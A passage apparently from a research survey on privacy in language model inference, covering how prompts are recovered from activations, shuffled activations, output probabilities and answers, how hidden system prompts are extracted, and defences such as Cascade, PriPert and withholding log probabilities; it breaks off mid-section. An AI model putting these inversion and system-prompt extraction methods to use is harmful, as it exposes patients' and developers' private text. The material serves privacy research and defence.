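There is less evidence for longer texts. Thomas and colleagues report that small-scale tests with more than 200 tokens still gave nearly perfect results, and Nikolaou and colleagues timed SipIt on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens. A clinic that sends a patient's record with its question could easily use several thousand tokens. Nothing in the method suggests it would stop working at that length, but it would take longer, and one early mistake could disrupt the recovery of everything after it.

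Running more layers on the client's computer doesn't prevent the provider from recovering the text. SipIt took only slightly longer on deep layers than on early ones. This contrasts with older methods that train a network to translate activations back into text. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues in which such a network scored about 60% near the last layers of two models, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented tokens.

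Researchers have since improved recovery in three ways. Fan and Wang describe a method by Dong and colleagues that makes deep layers easier to invert by searching a compact set of building blocks instead of all possible inputs. Another team trained a model to predict which input would produce a given activation. Qu and colleagues first estimate the numbers that represent each token, then use a language model to choose plausible words.

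Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text, and should have the same data-protection duties as someone who handles the text itself. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned what a model retains from its training texts, not the activations it computes from a user's prompt. The argument for equal duties is convincing when activations for every position are available. It also applies to stored KV caches, from which Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts.

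### ActInv: all the tokens at once

Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, recovers all the tokens in a prompt together. It starts with a random list of numbers for each position and runs the lists through the client's layers. It then repeatedly adjusts the lists to bring the output as close as possible to the activations the server received. Finally, it replaces each list with the token whose entry in the model's embedding table is nearest.

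The ActInv evaluation covered ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. It used texts from two collections. AlpacaEval contains 805 general questions and instructions, and its texts averaged 36 tokens. iCliniq contains 7,321 conversations between patients and doctors, which are much closer to what a clinic would send, and its texts averaged 112 tokens. The table shows the share of original tokens the attack recovered for the smallest and largest model in each family.

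| Model | General questions | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-1B | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.1% | 99.1% |

An attacker who recovers 99.5% of tokens misses about half a token in a medical text of average length. At 92.1%, the attacker misses about nine, which could include a drug name or a dose. Larger Falcon models leaked more than smaller ones, but the Qwen models showed no clear trend above the smallest size. These percentages count tokens, so they are not directly comparable with the exact-match rates of Thomas and colleagues, which count complete texts.

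The injectivity theorem's guarantee of exact recovery does not extend to ActInv, although Fan and Wang argue that their method inherits it. Under the theorem, two different sequences of tokens have different activations, but ActInv searches among arbitrary lists of numbers, most of which correspond to no token. Such a list could produce nearly the right activations without contradicting the theorem, and the search can also get stuck before it reaches the right answer. The scores below 100% suggest that one or the other sometimes happens.

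They also calculate that the work grows with the square of the prompt's length for ActInv and with its cube for SipIt, which would give ActInv a large advantage on long prompts. But the calculation assumes that a token-by-token attack reprocesses all the preceding text for each new token, and Thomas and colleagues avoid much of this by reusing earlier results.

### Why cryptographic inference is slow

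The provider would learn nothing from activations that it could process without reading. Secure multi-party computation makes this possible by dividing the work among several servers. According to Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, the result is the same as if one server had done the calculation openly. (Ritual is the company where Thomas and colleagues did their work.)

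A common technique is to split each number into random-looking parts. Suppose one entry of an activation is 7. The client sends 1,203 to one server and −1,196 to another. If the model multiplies this entry by 2, each server doubles its own part, and the client adds up the results:

2,406 + (−2,392) = 14

Neither server has seen the 7 or the 14. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum, so that each part alone is completely random.)

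This works well for additions and for multiplication by known weights, which make up most of a language model's calculations. But attention also uses exponentials, and e^(a + b) is not e^a + e^b, so the servers can't apply the function separately and add up the results. They have to exchange many messages or replace the function with an approximation that is easier to compute. Approximations can make the model's answers worse and still take more computation than the ordinary calculation.

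Thomas, Zahran and colleagues' blog post on *Cascade* compares two such systems, Puma and MPCFormer, on BERT-Large, an older and much smaller language model. Without either system, BERT-Large processed a 128-token text in 0.27 seconds. Puma took 74 seconds and exchanged 27 gigabytes of data, while MPCFormer took 141 seconds and exchanged 33 gigabytes. With Llama-2-7B, Puma takes about five minutes to process a 128-token prompt and produce a single word of the answer, which is too long to wait.

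### Three schemes that shuffled the activations

Three cheaper systems avoided the slowest steps by showing a server the actual numbers in a random order.

*PermLLM* (2024) uses secret sharing for most of the calculation and reveals shuffled values for functions such as those in attention. It reports a speed of 3 seconds per token on ChatGLM-6B, which is similar in size to Llama-2-7B. The paper calls the loss of privacy "negligible", but lists its non-standard security assumption about shuffling as the main limitation.

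STIP has three participants: the company that developed the model, the server that runs it and the user. The developer shuffles the model's weights and gives the server only the shuffled version. The user shuffles each token's list of numbers in a matching way, so the server's output is correct once the user unshuffles it. Centaur uses the same three roles but also splits values into secret shares during attention, because some of STIP's shuffles cancel out there and leave values unprotected.

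All three appealed to the number of possible orders, which is about 10^13,000 for a list with 4,096 entries. Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* adds that searching through separate options like these is often much harder than gradually adjusting a number towards the right value.

An attacker can still identify the tokens by sorting each activation's values, without undoing the shuffle. Suppose an activation is (3, −1, 5) and the server receives (5, 3, −1). The attacker computes the activation of a candidate token and sorts both lists. If the candidate is correct, both lists become (−1, 3, 5), so the token-by-token search can continue as before. This works if different tokens have different activations even after sorting, and they nearly always do.

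Shuffling the positions of the tokens fails for another reason. The model processes tokens from left to right, so each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The first activation depends on a single token, and the attacker can identify that token by comparing each candidate's activation with all the shuffled ones until one fits. The attacker can then use the first token to find the second in the same way, and continue through the text in order.

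The table shows how many of 1,000 passages Thomas and colleagues recovered perfectly from unshuffled activations, and from activations with both the token order and the entries within each activation shuffled.

| Layer | Gemma, normal | Gemma, shuffled | Llama, normal | Llama, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 98.9% |
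| 16 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 21 | 100% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 26 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.6% |

PermLLM reveals activations shuffled in this way. STIP and Centaur shuffle only the entries, but they also withhold the model's embedding table, which the attacker needs to compute candidates. Thomas and colleagues argue that this is a weak obstacle. In many models the embedding table is the transpose of the output matrix, which the server has in shuffled form. In other models, the server could collect the table's contents over many requests. The experiments tested the types of shuffling on two models but did not test complete installations of the three systems.

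They have not broken every kind of shuffling. If a scheme mixed all the entries of all the tokens together, an attacker could no longer sort each activation separately. PermLLM does this for some functions but uses the weaker shuffle for others, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of those.

### A security proof that measured the wrong thing

STIP and Centaur also relied on a theorem about *distance correlation*, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers are related. By this measure, a randomly transformed and shuffled vector is, on average, no more strongly related to the original than a single number computed at random from the original. Both papers argued that the transformed vector was therefore safe to share, because nobody could reconstruct thousands of entries from one number.

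Thomas and colleagues found three problems with this. The first is that an attacker with a list of candidates only needs to tell them apart, and one number can be enough. For example, an eight-digit number can identify one patient in a hospital's register, even if it contains little information about that patient. The researchers proved that random one-number summaries of different activations often stay distinguishable, though they did not test an attack that uses only such summaries.

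Distance correlation also doesn't measure whether someone can recover the original data. A hospital could replace its patient numbers with random codes that have almost no statistical relationship to them, and anyone with the conversion table could still reverse every code. Thomas and colleagues prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another but be easier to reconstruct.

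The theorem treats each vector in isolation. In a language model, each activation also depends on the tokens before it, and the attack uses this dependence.

### Noise on top of shuffling

Thomas and colleagues then tried three ways to stop their own attack on Gemma: adding noise to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, putting a random list in front of the prompt, and storing the model's weights with fewer bits. The table gives the highest ROUGE-L score (out of 100) at any layer and the model's score, relative to the unchanged model, on LiveBench, a general test of language, reasoning and mathematics.

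| Change | Normal activations | Shuffled entries and tokens | Model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Weak noise | 93 | 7 | 101% |
| Noise ten times as strong | 91 | 1 | 6% |
| Random list in front | 93 | 19 | 103% |
| 8-bit weights | 89 | 73 | 98% |
| 4-bit weights | 88 | 71 | 92% |

(The scores slightly above 100% are within the normal variation of the test.)

Noise alone did very little to stop the attack. Even when the stronger noise made the model almost useless, the attacker still recovered most of the text. But combining weak noise with shuffling lowered the attack's score to 7 with no measurable loss of quality, and the researchers suggest that this combination might repair STIP and Centaur.

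They add that a defence has to pass this test, but that passing doesn't prove it secure. The attack wasn't designed for activations that were both noisy and shuffled. Weak noise also seemed to protect text embeddings until Wang and colleagues learned to remove it, which is a reason for caution here.

### Cascade: no machine gets the whole prompt

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the team's main proposal, divides the activations by token among several machines without disguising them. Most operations in a language model treat each token separately, so each machine can carry them out on its own share. Attention combines tokens, so a second group of machines calculates partial results from small sets of queries, keys and values, and the first group combines those results. The final answer is the same as in ordinary inference.

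The protection comes from the gaps. Suppose a machine knows the first two tokens and next has the activation of the seventh. That activation depends on all seven tokens, so the machine's operator would have to guess tokens three to seven together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, there are

256,000^5 ≈ 10^27

combinations. At one billion attempts per second, trying them all would take more than 30 billion years. An attacker can rule out many unlikely words, but even with only 1,000 possibilities per position, a gap of five leaves 10^15 combinations, and a wider gap leaves many more.

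Each machine receives tokens in runs, for example eight neighbouring tokens, then a long gap, then eight more. An attacker can also guess the missing words from the ones nearby. Thomas and colleagues trained models to do this, and the table gives the models' ROUGE-L scores for activations from Gemma's first layer.

| Neighbouring tokens per run | 4 machines | 8 machines | 12 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
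| 1 | 70 | 47 | 35 |
| 4 | 43 | 29 | 23 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 19 |

The researchers recommend runs of at least eight tokens and at least eight machines in the first group. These settings make sense for a long document, but they would not protect the clinic's question. If each word is one token, the first eight are "Can a woman of 62 with Parkinson's disease", and they would all go to the same machine. That machine could read them without inverting anything, because before the first layer it holds the tokens' rows from the public table, which anyone can look up. The researchers say Cascade is unsuitable where every token must stay secret, although cryptographic methods could protect the early steps with additional overhead.

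Cascade also assumes that the machines follow the protocol and do not share what they receive, and its analysis covers each machine only in isolation. If a single cloud company ran all of them, it could put the activations back together and use the original attack. The clinic would therefore have to trust several operators not to cooperate, instead of trusting one company to keep its promise. Secure multi-party computation needs similar independence between servers, but the operator of a single server learns nothing about the prompt, while the operator of a Cascade machine can read that machine's share of it.

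In return, Cascade ran roughly 47 times faster than Puma on BERT-Large, using eight machines in the first group and 18 in total. It took 1.6 seconds, about six times as long as an ordinary calculation, and exchanged 0.2 gigabytes of data, compared with Puma's 27.

The published times for larger models were measured in a weaker setting, with only two machines in the first group. A 128-token prompt took 12.7 seconds with Llama-2-7B and 22.7 seconds with Llama-2-13B. The privacy tests start at four machines in that group, where the attacker still scored up to 70. The published times therefore don't show how long Cascade would take on a large model with the recommended protection.

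### Noise in the right direction

Fan and Wang published a newer defence, PriPert, together with ActInv. PriPert uses the usual single client and single server, so it doesn't depend on several independent operators.

They first measured how hard each layer is to invert. Their *perturbation amplification factor* describes how much a small change in an activation increases the attacker's uncertainty about the input. A little noise makes the reconstruction much worse when the factor is high, but the attacker can ignore the noise when it is low. The factor varies a lot between layers, so an attack's success depends on where the model is split between client and server, though giving the client more layers does not reliably reduce what the attack recovers.

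The direction of the noise also matters. Random noise spreads evenly in all directions, and much of it has little effect on the reconstruction. PriPert searches for a disturbance that makes the reconstructed input as wrong as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. This could explain why ActInv succeeded against two common defences, adding random noise and removing some activation entries, since neither targets the direction that most damages the reconstruction.

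Fan and Wang report that PriPert reduces ActInv's success considerably more than these defences do, with a small loss in the quality of the model's output. A clinic would have to decide whether even a small loss is acceptable when the question is about a drug. PriPert also requires extra computation from the client, which has to find the right disturbance before it sends the activations to the server. Split inference was meant to reduce the client's computation.

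PriPert has no guarantee like that of secure multi-party computation. Its results against ActInv don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows how PriPert chooses its noise and designs the attack accordingly.

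## Outputs: recovering a prompt from probabilities or answers

Even if the clinic disguised its activations perfectly, the server in split inference would still compute the next-token probabilities and pick every word of the answer. Both depend on the prompt, so an observer can try to reconstruct the prompt from them. The full list of probabilities reveals much more about the prompt than the words do.

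### Traces in the unlikely words

Suppose that a model receives two questions:

> Can a woman of 62 with Parkinson's disease take metoclopramide?
>
> Can a woman of 62 with a blocked bowel take metoclopramide?

The drug is unsuitable for both patients, so both answers begin with "No". But the model also gives a probability to every other token in its vocabulary. The figures might look like this (they are invented):

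| Possible first word | Parkinson's disease | Blocked bowel |
|---|---|---|
| No | 90% | 90% |
| She | 6% | 6% |
| Dopamine | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Surgery | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Someone with the full list of probabilities can tell the two questions apart, because "Dopamine" is 2,000 times as likely after the first as after the second. The word "No" alone wouldn't be enough. The probability of "Dopamine" is very useful for guessing the question, even though the model would hardly ever start an answer with that word.

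In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether real models leave such traces. They replaced one word near the beginning of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities for the original and edited texts at various distances after the change. The difference faded with distance on a measure that mostly reflects the likely words. But when they compared the stored probabilities bit by bit, differences remained, mainly for unlikely words.

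### Who has the output but not the prompt

An ordinary provider already has the prompt, so it doesn't need to recover it from outputs. In most of these studies, the attacker is a customer who wants the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that an app's developer puts before every user's question.

The results apply to a provider when it handles outputs without the matching prompts. Some developers use the probabilities to measure the model's confidence. If the clinic sent its answers and these confidence scores to an outside monitoring company but left out the questions, the results would apply to that company. They would also apply to a provider that deletes prompts but keeps the rest of its logs.

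*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which several machines each run a few of a model's layers. The last machine produces the answer and never receives the text of the prompt. But it usually receives the activations of the prompt's tokens, which it needs to run its layers, and these are a better source for recovering the prompt than the answer is. Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every prompt from activations late in the model. Inverting the output is therefore mainly useful to a machine that does only the final step, or one that receives the activations in protected form.

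A provider in one of these positions would have some advantages over a customer, because it may have the full probabilities and the model's weights, and it can run the model on millions of other prompts to get training data. But a customer can question an app with a hidden system prompt as often as they like, while a company that holds logs usually has one answer to each question.

### The first attempt, in 2023

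Morris and colleagues collected 2.33 million prompts and, for each one, recorded the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B computed for the next token. They then trained T5-base, a much smaller language model, to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities.

This model reconstructed 23% of new prompts exactly for the chat version of Llama 2, with a BLEU score of 58, and 27% for the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A T5 model trained instead to recover each prompt from the text of a single answer reconstructed none exactly and had a BLEU score of 26.

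A partial list of probabilities was much less useful than the full list. The probabilities of likely words mattered most, but reconstructions stayed poor until the researchers restored almost all the probabilities.

The mistakes were often in the names. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. In the reconstruction, the question was whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize, with the right publication year for the wrong book. A similar error in the clinic's question might change both the drug and the disease, and the patient's information would stay private.

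### Why 32,000 probabilities fit into 4,200 numbers

The 2023 method used only the first token's probabilities. Full lists of probabilities for every token of an answer would have been too large to handle, and a customer would have needed a huge number of requests to collect them. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) solved both problems with a method called PILS, described in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*.

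PILS relies on how a language model computes its probabilities. The last activation h is a list of D numbers. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get a score ℓ for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

ℓ = Wh

V is much larger than D. In Llama 2 7B, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores cannot vary independently and lie in a D-dimensional subspace. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) had used the same fact to estimate the hidden size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from its outputs.

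The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(ℓ_i) / (e^(ℓ_1) + … + e^(ℓ_V))

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels out when one log probability is subtracted from another:

log p_i − log p_j = ℓ_i − ℓ_j

A small example is a model whose last activation is two numbers, a and b, and whose four vocabulary words have the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. Subtracting the first word's log probability from the other three gives b − a, b and −b. The first two differences are enough to work out a and b, so the fourth word's probability adds no information to the other three.

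In general, D + 1 probabilities are enough if the chosen tokens are not redundant. Nazir and colleagues picked D + 100 tokens at random to be safe, or about 4,200 for Llama 2 7B. The compression loses nothing except through rounding. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker would need about 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277, so 21 steps would require fewer probabilities than one step without compression.

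The compressed list is the model's last activation in a different form. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues therefore implies that a full list of probabilities should nearly always belong to only one prompt. Like its predecessor, PILS trains T5 to make a good guess at that prompt instead of searching for it.

### Why later steps help

Each step of the answer produces a new list of probabilities, and different parts of the prompt affect different steps. At the first step, the only likely words may be "No" and "She". The patient's disease affects the probabilities more when the model generates the explanation for its answer.

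Nazir and colleagues tracked this process for individual prompts. In one prompt, the words "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after several steps. "Afraid" became recoverable when the model wrote "fear", so a person reading the answer could have guessed it too. "Felt" became recoverable when the model wrote "have", which would have given a reader little clue to it.

The table shows how many prompts to Llama 2 Chat each method recovered exactly. The first column of results is for prompts of the same kind as the training data. The others are for coding requests and for conversation prompts Anthropic collected, neither of which were in the training data.

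| Method | What it uses | Similar prompts | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, best version | probabilities, 1 step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| output2prompt | text of 64 answers | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | probabilities, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS | probabilities, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS | probabilities, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

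With one step, PILS does about as well as the 2023 method, which is expected because both have the same information. The three PILS rows are the clearest evidence that extra steps help. The comparison with output2prompt, which uses only text, is harder to interpret because output2prompt was trained on 30,000 prompts and PILS on about 2 million.

The researchers trained the 64-step version on only 32 steps, but it still improved when given more. On coding requests, a version trained on 16 steps went from 23% to 57% when given 32 steps.

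PILS did worse on Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model. A 32-step version recovered 33% of the similar prompts and 5% of the conversation prompts, compared with 45% and 10% for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes it harder to invert. Both models are old, so the table is a poor guide to recovery rates for current models.

PILS also has to be trained on the model it attacks. The version trained on Llama 2 did much worse than output2prompt when applied to Mistral 7B. Retraining is a serious obstacle for an outsider who can't afford to collect new training data, but not for a company that runs the model.

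### Hidden system messages

System prompts are much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues tried PILS on two public collections, one of role instructions for ChatGPT and one of prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customized chatbots. The BLEU scores were 8 and 11 respectively, compared with 79 for ordinary prompts similar to the training data. After further training on 50 examples from each collection, the score for the GPT Store prompts rose to 16.

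These scores were still better than output2prompt's, but a reconstruction that scores this low shares only scattered phrases with the original. Nazir and colleagues think the scores are low because companies train chat models not to reveal their instructions. System prompts are also longer and contain more separate instructions, as Ye and colleagues point out, and the inverter had trained mostly on short requests.

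This case is less worrying for the clinic because its system prompt would probably contain instructions about tone and format, while patient details would be in the questions.

### How many probabilities an observer needs

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured how prompt recovery depends on how much output an observer has. Its method, SODA, uses the model's weights to search for a prompt that produces the observed output, without training an inverter. Because it needs the weights, it is better suited to whoever runs the model than to an outside customer.

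The table gives the share of prompts that SODA recovered exactly from a very small model, TinyStories-33M. The prompts were one to three random tokens long.

| Probabilities known for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the text | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The most likely token's | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
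| The top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

A hundred probabilities are almost as useful here as the full list for recovering the prompt, and even one per token helps a lot if the answer is long. Morris and colleagues had found that their inverter needed nearly the whole list, but that was more a limit of their trained model than of the information in the probabilities.

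SODA also checked whether each prompt it found was the original. With only one output token and no probabilities, 98% of the prompts that fitted the output were not the original, because different prompts can produce the same output, as when two questions both get the answer "No". With at least two output tokens and one probability for each, every prompt that fitted was the original.

The search becomes harder as prompts get longer. With the full probabilities of one output token and a much longer search, SODA recovered 98.5% of random five-token prompts given to TinyStories-33M, but only 14% of ten-token prompts. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model, it recovered 42% at five tokens and none at ten. Natural sentences were easier to recover, and with 100 restarts SODA recovered some that were up to 17 tokens long.

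The clinic's ten-word question would be near the limit of this method, because an observer who has only the output must find all the tokens together, rather than one at a time as they could with activations.

Skapars and colleagues also tested SODA on 5,000 made-up prompts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details. It recovered none of the prompts completely, but it got 139 private tokens right, less than 1% of the private tokens in the prompts. These included parts of passwords and identity card numbers. The researchers conclude that only an attacker with a large collection of outputs would be a threat. A company that stores other people's logs would have such a collection.

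### Answers without probabilities

Often the observer sees only the text of the answers, not the probabilities. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduces output2prompt for this case, an inverter that reads up to 64 different answers to the same prompt and guesses the prompt.

Many answers can partly make up for the missing probabilities because the answers are sampled from those probabilities. If "Dopamine" has a 0.2% chance of being the first word, it has a 12% chance of starting at least one of 64 answers. The later words vary too, and each answer may repeat a different part of the question. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the recovered prompts rose with the number of answers and levelled off at about 64. Using 256 answers raised the BLEU score only from 56.8 to 57.7.

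Every answer from the clinic's chatbot depends on the same system prompt, so somebody who stores the answers would soon have plenty, even though the clinic has no reason to ask the same question 64 times. To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked each chatbot to describe itself, suggest questions, list its uses and compare itself with ChatGPT. A monitoring company couldn't choose the questions, so the answers it collected would be less convenient to work with.

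The output2prompt method reached a BLEU score of 37 on system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written for the experiment, but only 6 on real ones from the GPT Store. It also can't recover instructions that haven't affected any answer. For example, if a chatbot changes its role when a user types a secret keyword, its answers contain no sign of the second role until someone types the keyword.

*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024), by Hanqing Li and Diego Klabjan, needs only five answers and no training, because a language model guesses the prompt and improves its guesses. The method did badly in a later comparison in *PTP* (2026), by Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, with a BLEU score of about 2.

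Suhail and colleagues' own method recovers a prompt from a single answer. They trained a model to generate text backwards, so it reads the answer from end to beginning and then continues into the prompt. Most of the training text came from the target model, and they added 400 real prompts at the end. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, the method's BLEU score was 63, compared with 41 for the best version of output2prompt.

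They also report an "exact" score of 65%. This can't be the share of prompts recovered completely, so although it looks higher than anything PILS achieved, it isn't comparable with the exact-match rates in the PILS table. Every perfect reconstruction scores 100% for overlapping tokens, so if 65% of prompts had been recovered completely, the average overlap score would be at least 65%, but it is slightly lower. The "exact" score fell to 17% when the answers came from Llama 2 instead of Qwen.

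### Using the model to invert itself

Ye and colleagues' method, Inv²A, also works with one answer. It is based on the idea that a model that has learned to produce answers from prompts has also learned something about how to recover prompts from answers. Under this *invariant latent space hypothesis*, different answers to one prompt should share a common meaning inside the model, and the model's internal representations should work in both directions.

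Simply giving the answer back to the model doesn't work. In a test with GPT-2, this produced a BLEU score of less than 5. Inv²A therefore puts a small trained network in front of the model:

1. The network learns to give similar representations to different answers to the same prompt.
2. It then learns from pairs of answers and prompts to turn an answer into a list of numbers from which the model can write the prompt.
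3. During an attack, the network converts the observed answer, and the unchanged model writes its guess.

To use Inv²A, the observer needs the model's weights, which a machine in a distributed system would at least partly have. Inv²A uses the model itself for much of the prompt recovery, so it matched output2prompt's performance with 20% to 30% of the training data.

### The wording and the request

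The studies also used GPT-4o to judge the reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked it whether the original prompt and the reconstruction would probably lead to similar answers. The table compares these judgments with exact recovery for Llama 2 Chat. In the rows from Ye and colleagues, output2prompt was trained on the same smaller datasets as Inv²A.

| Test | Answers used | Exact match | Judged similar |
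|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt, prompts like its training data | 64 | 21.1% | 82.9% |
| output2prompt, ChatGPT users' prompts | 64 | close to 0% | 43.8% |
| output2prompt, user prompts (Ye and colleagues) | 1 | 4.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o with four examples, user prompts (Ye and colleagues) | 1 | 4.3% | 65.4% |
| Inv²A, user prompts | 1 | 10.4% | 74.5% |
| Inv²A, made-up system prompts | 8 | 0.4% | 94.2% |

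Recovering what a prompt asks is much easier than recovering its exact wording. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" was recovered as "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?", which counts as a failure under exact match.

With only four examples and no other training for the task, GPT-4o recovered the request about two-thirds of the time, so a careful reader can infer much of the request's meaning from the answer. A specially trained inverter adds more when the answer is less explicit or when the exact details matter.

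Some studies compare the embeddings of the original and recovered prompts to measure how similar their meanings are, but these scores are hard to interpret. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5's guesses had a BLEU score of 4 but a similarity of 78 out of 100. Output2prompt's similarity of 84 on ChatGPT users' prompts is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Nazir and colleagues left this measure out because nearly everything scores high on it.

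Some details of a prompt cannot be recovered from the text of the answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3−1" and "1+1", which both produce the answer "2". Similarly, if the clinic's answer doesn't mention the patient's age, an inverter can only guess it.

### Withholding the probabilities

In 2023, returning only the words was not enough to hide a model's token probabilities, because many APIs let customers add a *logit bias*, a bonus to a chosen token's score. The bonus a token needs to overtake the highest-scoring token shows the gap between their scores, so a customer could work out the hidden probabilities one by one through repeated queries.

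*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how to steal part of a model rather than prompts, but some of the same defenses apply. The attack is ten times cheaper for a customer who can set a logit bias and see log probabilities in the same request, so the paper suggests forbidding this combination or limiting the number of logit bias requests for each prompt. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the output. Removing logit bias would block PILS for outsiders, according to Nazir and colleagues, but customers would lose a useful feature.

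Customers' posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that it has also restricted the probabilities themselves. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a customer shows a working request for the top 20 log probabilities from a GPT-4.1 model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have returned none since o1-preview, according to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message customers got from the GPT-5 series. But a customer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get log probabilities from those two models by switching reasoning off. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the posts don't establish its policy for the current ones.

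Twenty probabilities per token are far too few for PILS, which needs thousands. They might be enough for SODA, but only if the prompt is short and the attacker has access to the model's weights.

Returning only text and always choosing the most likely token doesn't fully protect prompts, though Morris and colleagues called it the only foolproof protection in 2023. SODA later recovered 17% of its very short prompts under these conditions. Making the answers more random doesn't help much. When Ye and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.5 to 2, Inv²A's BLEU score fell only from 35 to 30. Adding noise inside the model worked better, but even the best compromise they found reduced the quality of the model's own answers by about 8%.

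All these restrictions apply to customers, not to the company that runs the model. For the clinic, it matters whether that company stores the probabilities, and for how long. Skapars and colleagues recommend that agreements on user data explicitly cover the storage and transmission of these probabilities. The agreement should also cover the answers, because a company that deletes the clinic's questions but keeps the answers can still recover much of what the clinic asked.

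## Predictions: hiding a classifier's verdict from its host

Some services return a verdict instead of a written answer. They use a *classifier*, a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as diseases, and gives each class a score. The provider that hosts the classifier can read the verdict even when the input is disguised. Yao and colleagues give the example of an online diagnosis service, and in 2024 they proposed a way to hide the verdict as well.

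### What verdicts give away

A provider that can't tell which patient a verdict belongs to can still count the verdicts. Suppose the clinic sends 200 disguised descriptions in a week and the model labels 60 of them as influenza. The provider can then infer that the clinic is seeing an outbreak without reading any symptoms. Yao and colleagues warn that such totals reveal how common each disease is among a service's users.

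Even a harmless verdict can reveal a sensitive fact if the provider built the classifier for that purpose. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained a smile detector on photographs of faces so that its score also revealed whether the person was white. In the simplest version, the provider trains a second classifier for the secret attribute and adds the two results with weights such as 0.8 and 0.2. A clinic that asked whether a case was urgent would then get 0 or 0.2 for "no" and 0.8 or 1 for "yes", and the provider could tell from the exact score whether the patient was pregnant. Encrypting the input doesn't help if the provider sees the score. Ordinary classifiers leaked little in this way, so this is a risk only with a provider that sets out to do it.

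### A definition of decision privacy

Yao and colleagues define decision privacy with this condition:

|Pr[M(E(x)) = c_i] − 1/n| ≤ ε

Here x is the client's text, E is the disguise and M is the model, so M(E(x)) is the verdict that the provider sees. There are n possible classes, and c_i is any one of them. Pr stands for probability, and 1/n is the chance that a blind guess is right. The number ε, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the largest deviation from blind guessing that the client accepts. With two classes and ε = 0.1, each verdict has to appear with a probability between 40% and 60%, whatever the patient has. With two classes and ε = 0.5, the condition rules out nothing. (This ε limits a difference between probabilities, while the ε of differential privacy limits a ratio.)

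A model that gave random verdicts would meet the condition and be useless. The client therefore also needs a decoding procedure, D, that recovers the true verdict from the visible ones. Input privacy has a different goal:

- Input privacy: M(E(x)) ≈ M(x)
- Decision privacy: M(E(x)) looks random, but D(M(E(x))) ≈ M(x)

A good input disguise leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, so the provider still sees the result, such as a diagnosis. PP-BERT, for example, adds noise to the numbers that represent each token. In one test on film reviews, the model still classified 90.9% of them correctly, and the provider saw the same verdicts as the client.

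### Steering the verdict with a second text

Instance-Obfuscated Inference (IoI), a method by Yao and colleagues, attaches another text, called an *obfuscator*, to the real one. It borrows the idea from mixup, which trains models on blends of two examples and their labels. An earlier method, DataMix, did something similar with images, according to the 2021 survey *Image Mixing and Deleting for Data Augmentation*. The cloud classified blends of two private images, and only the client knew how to separate the predictions.

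IoI works like this:

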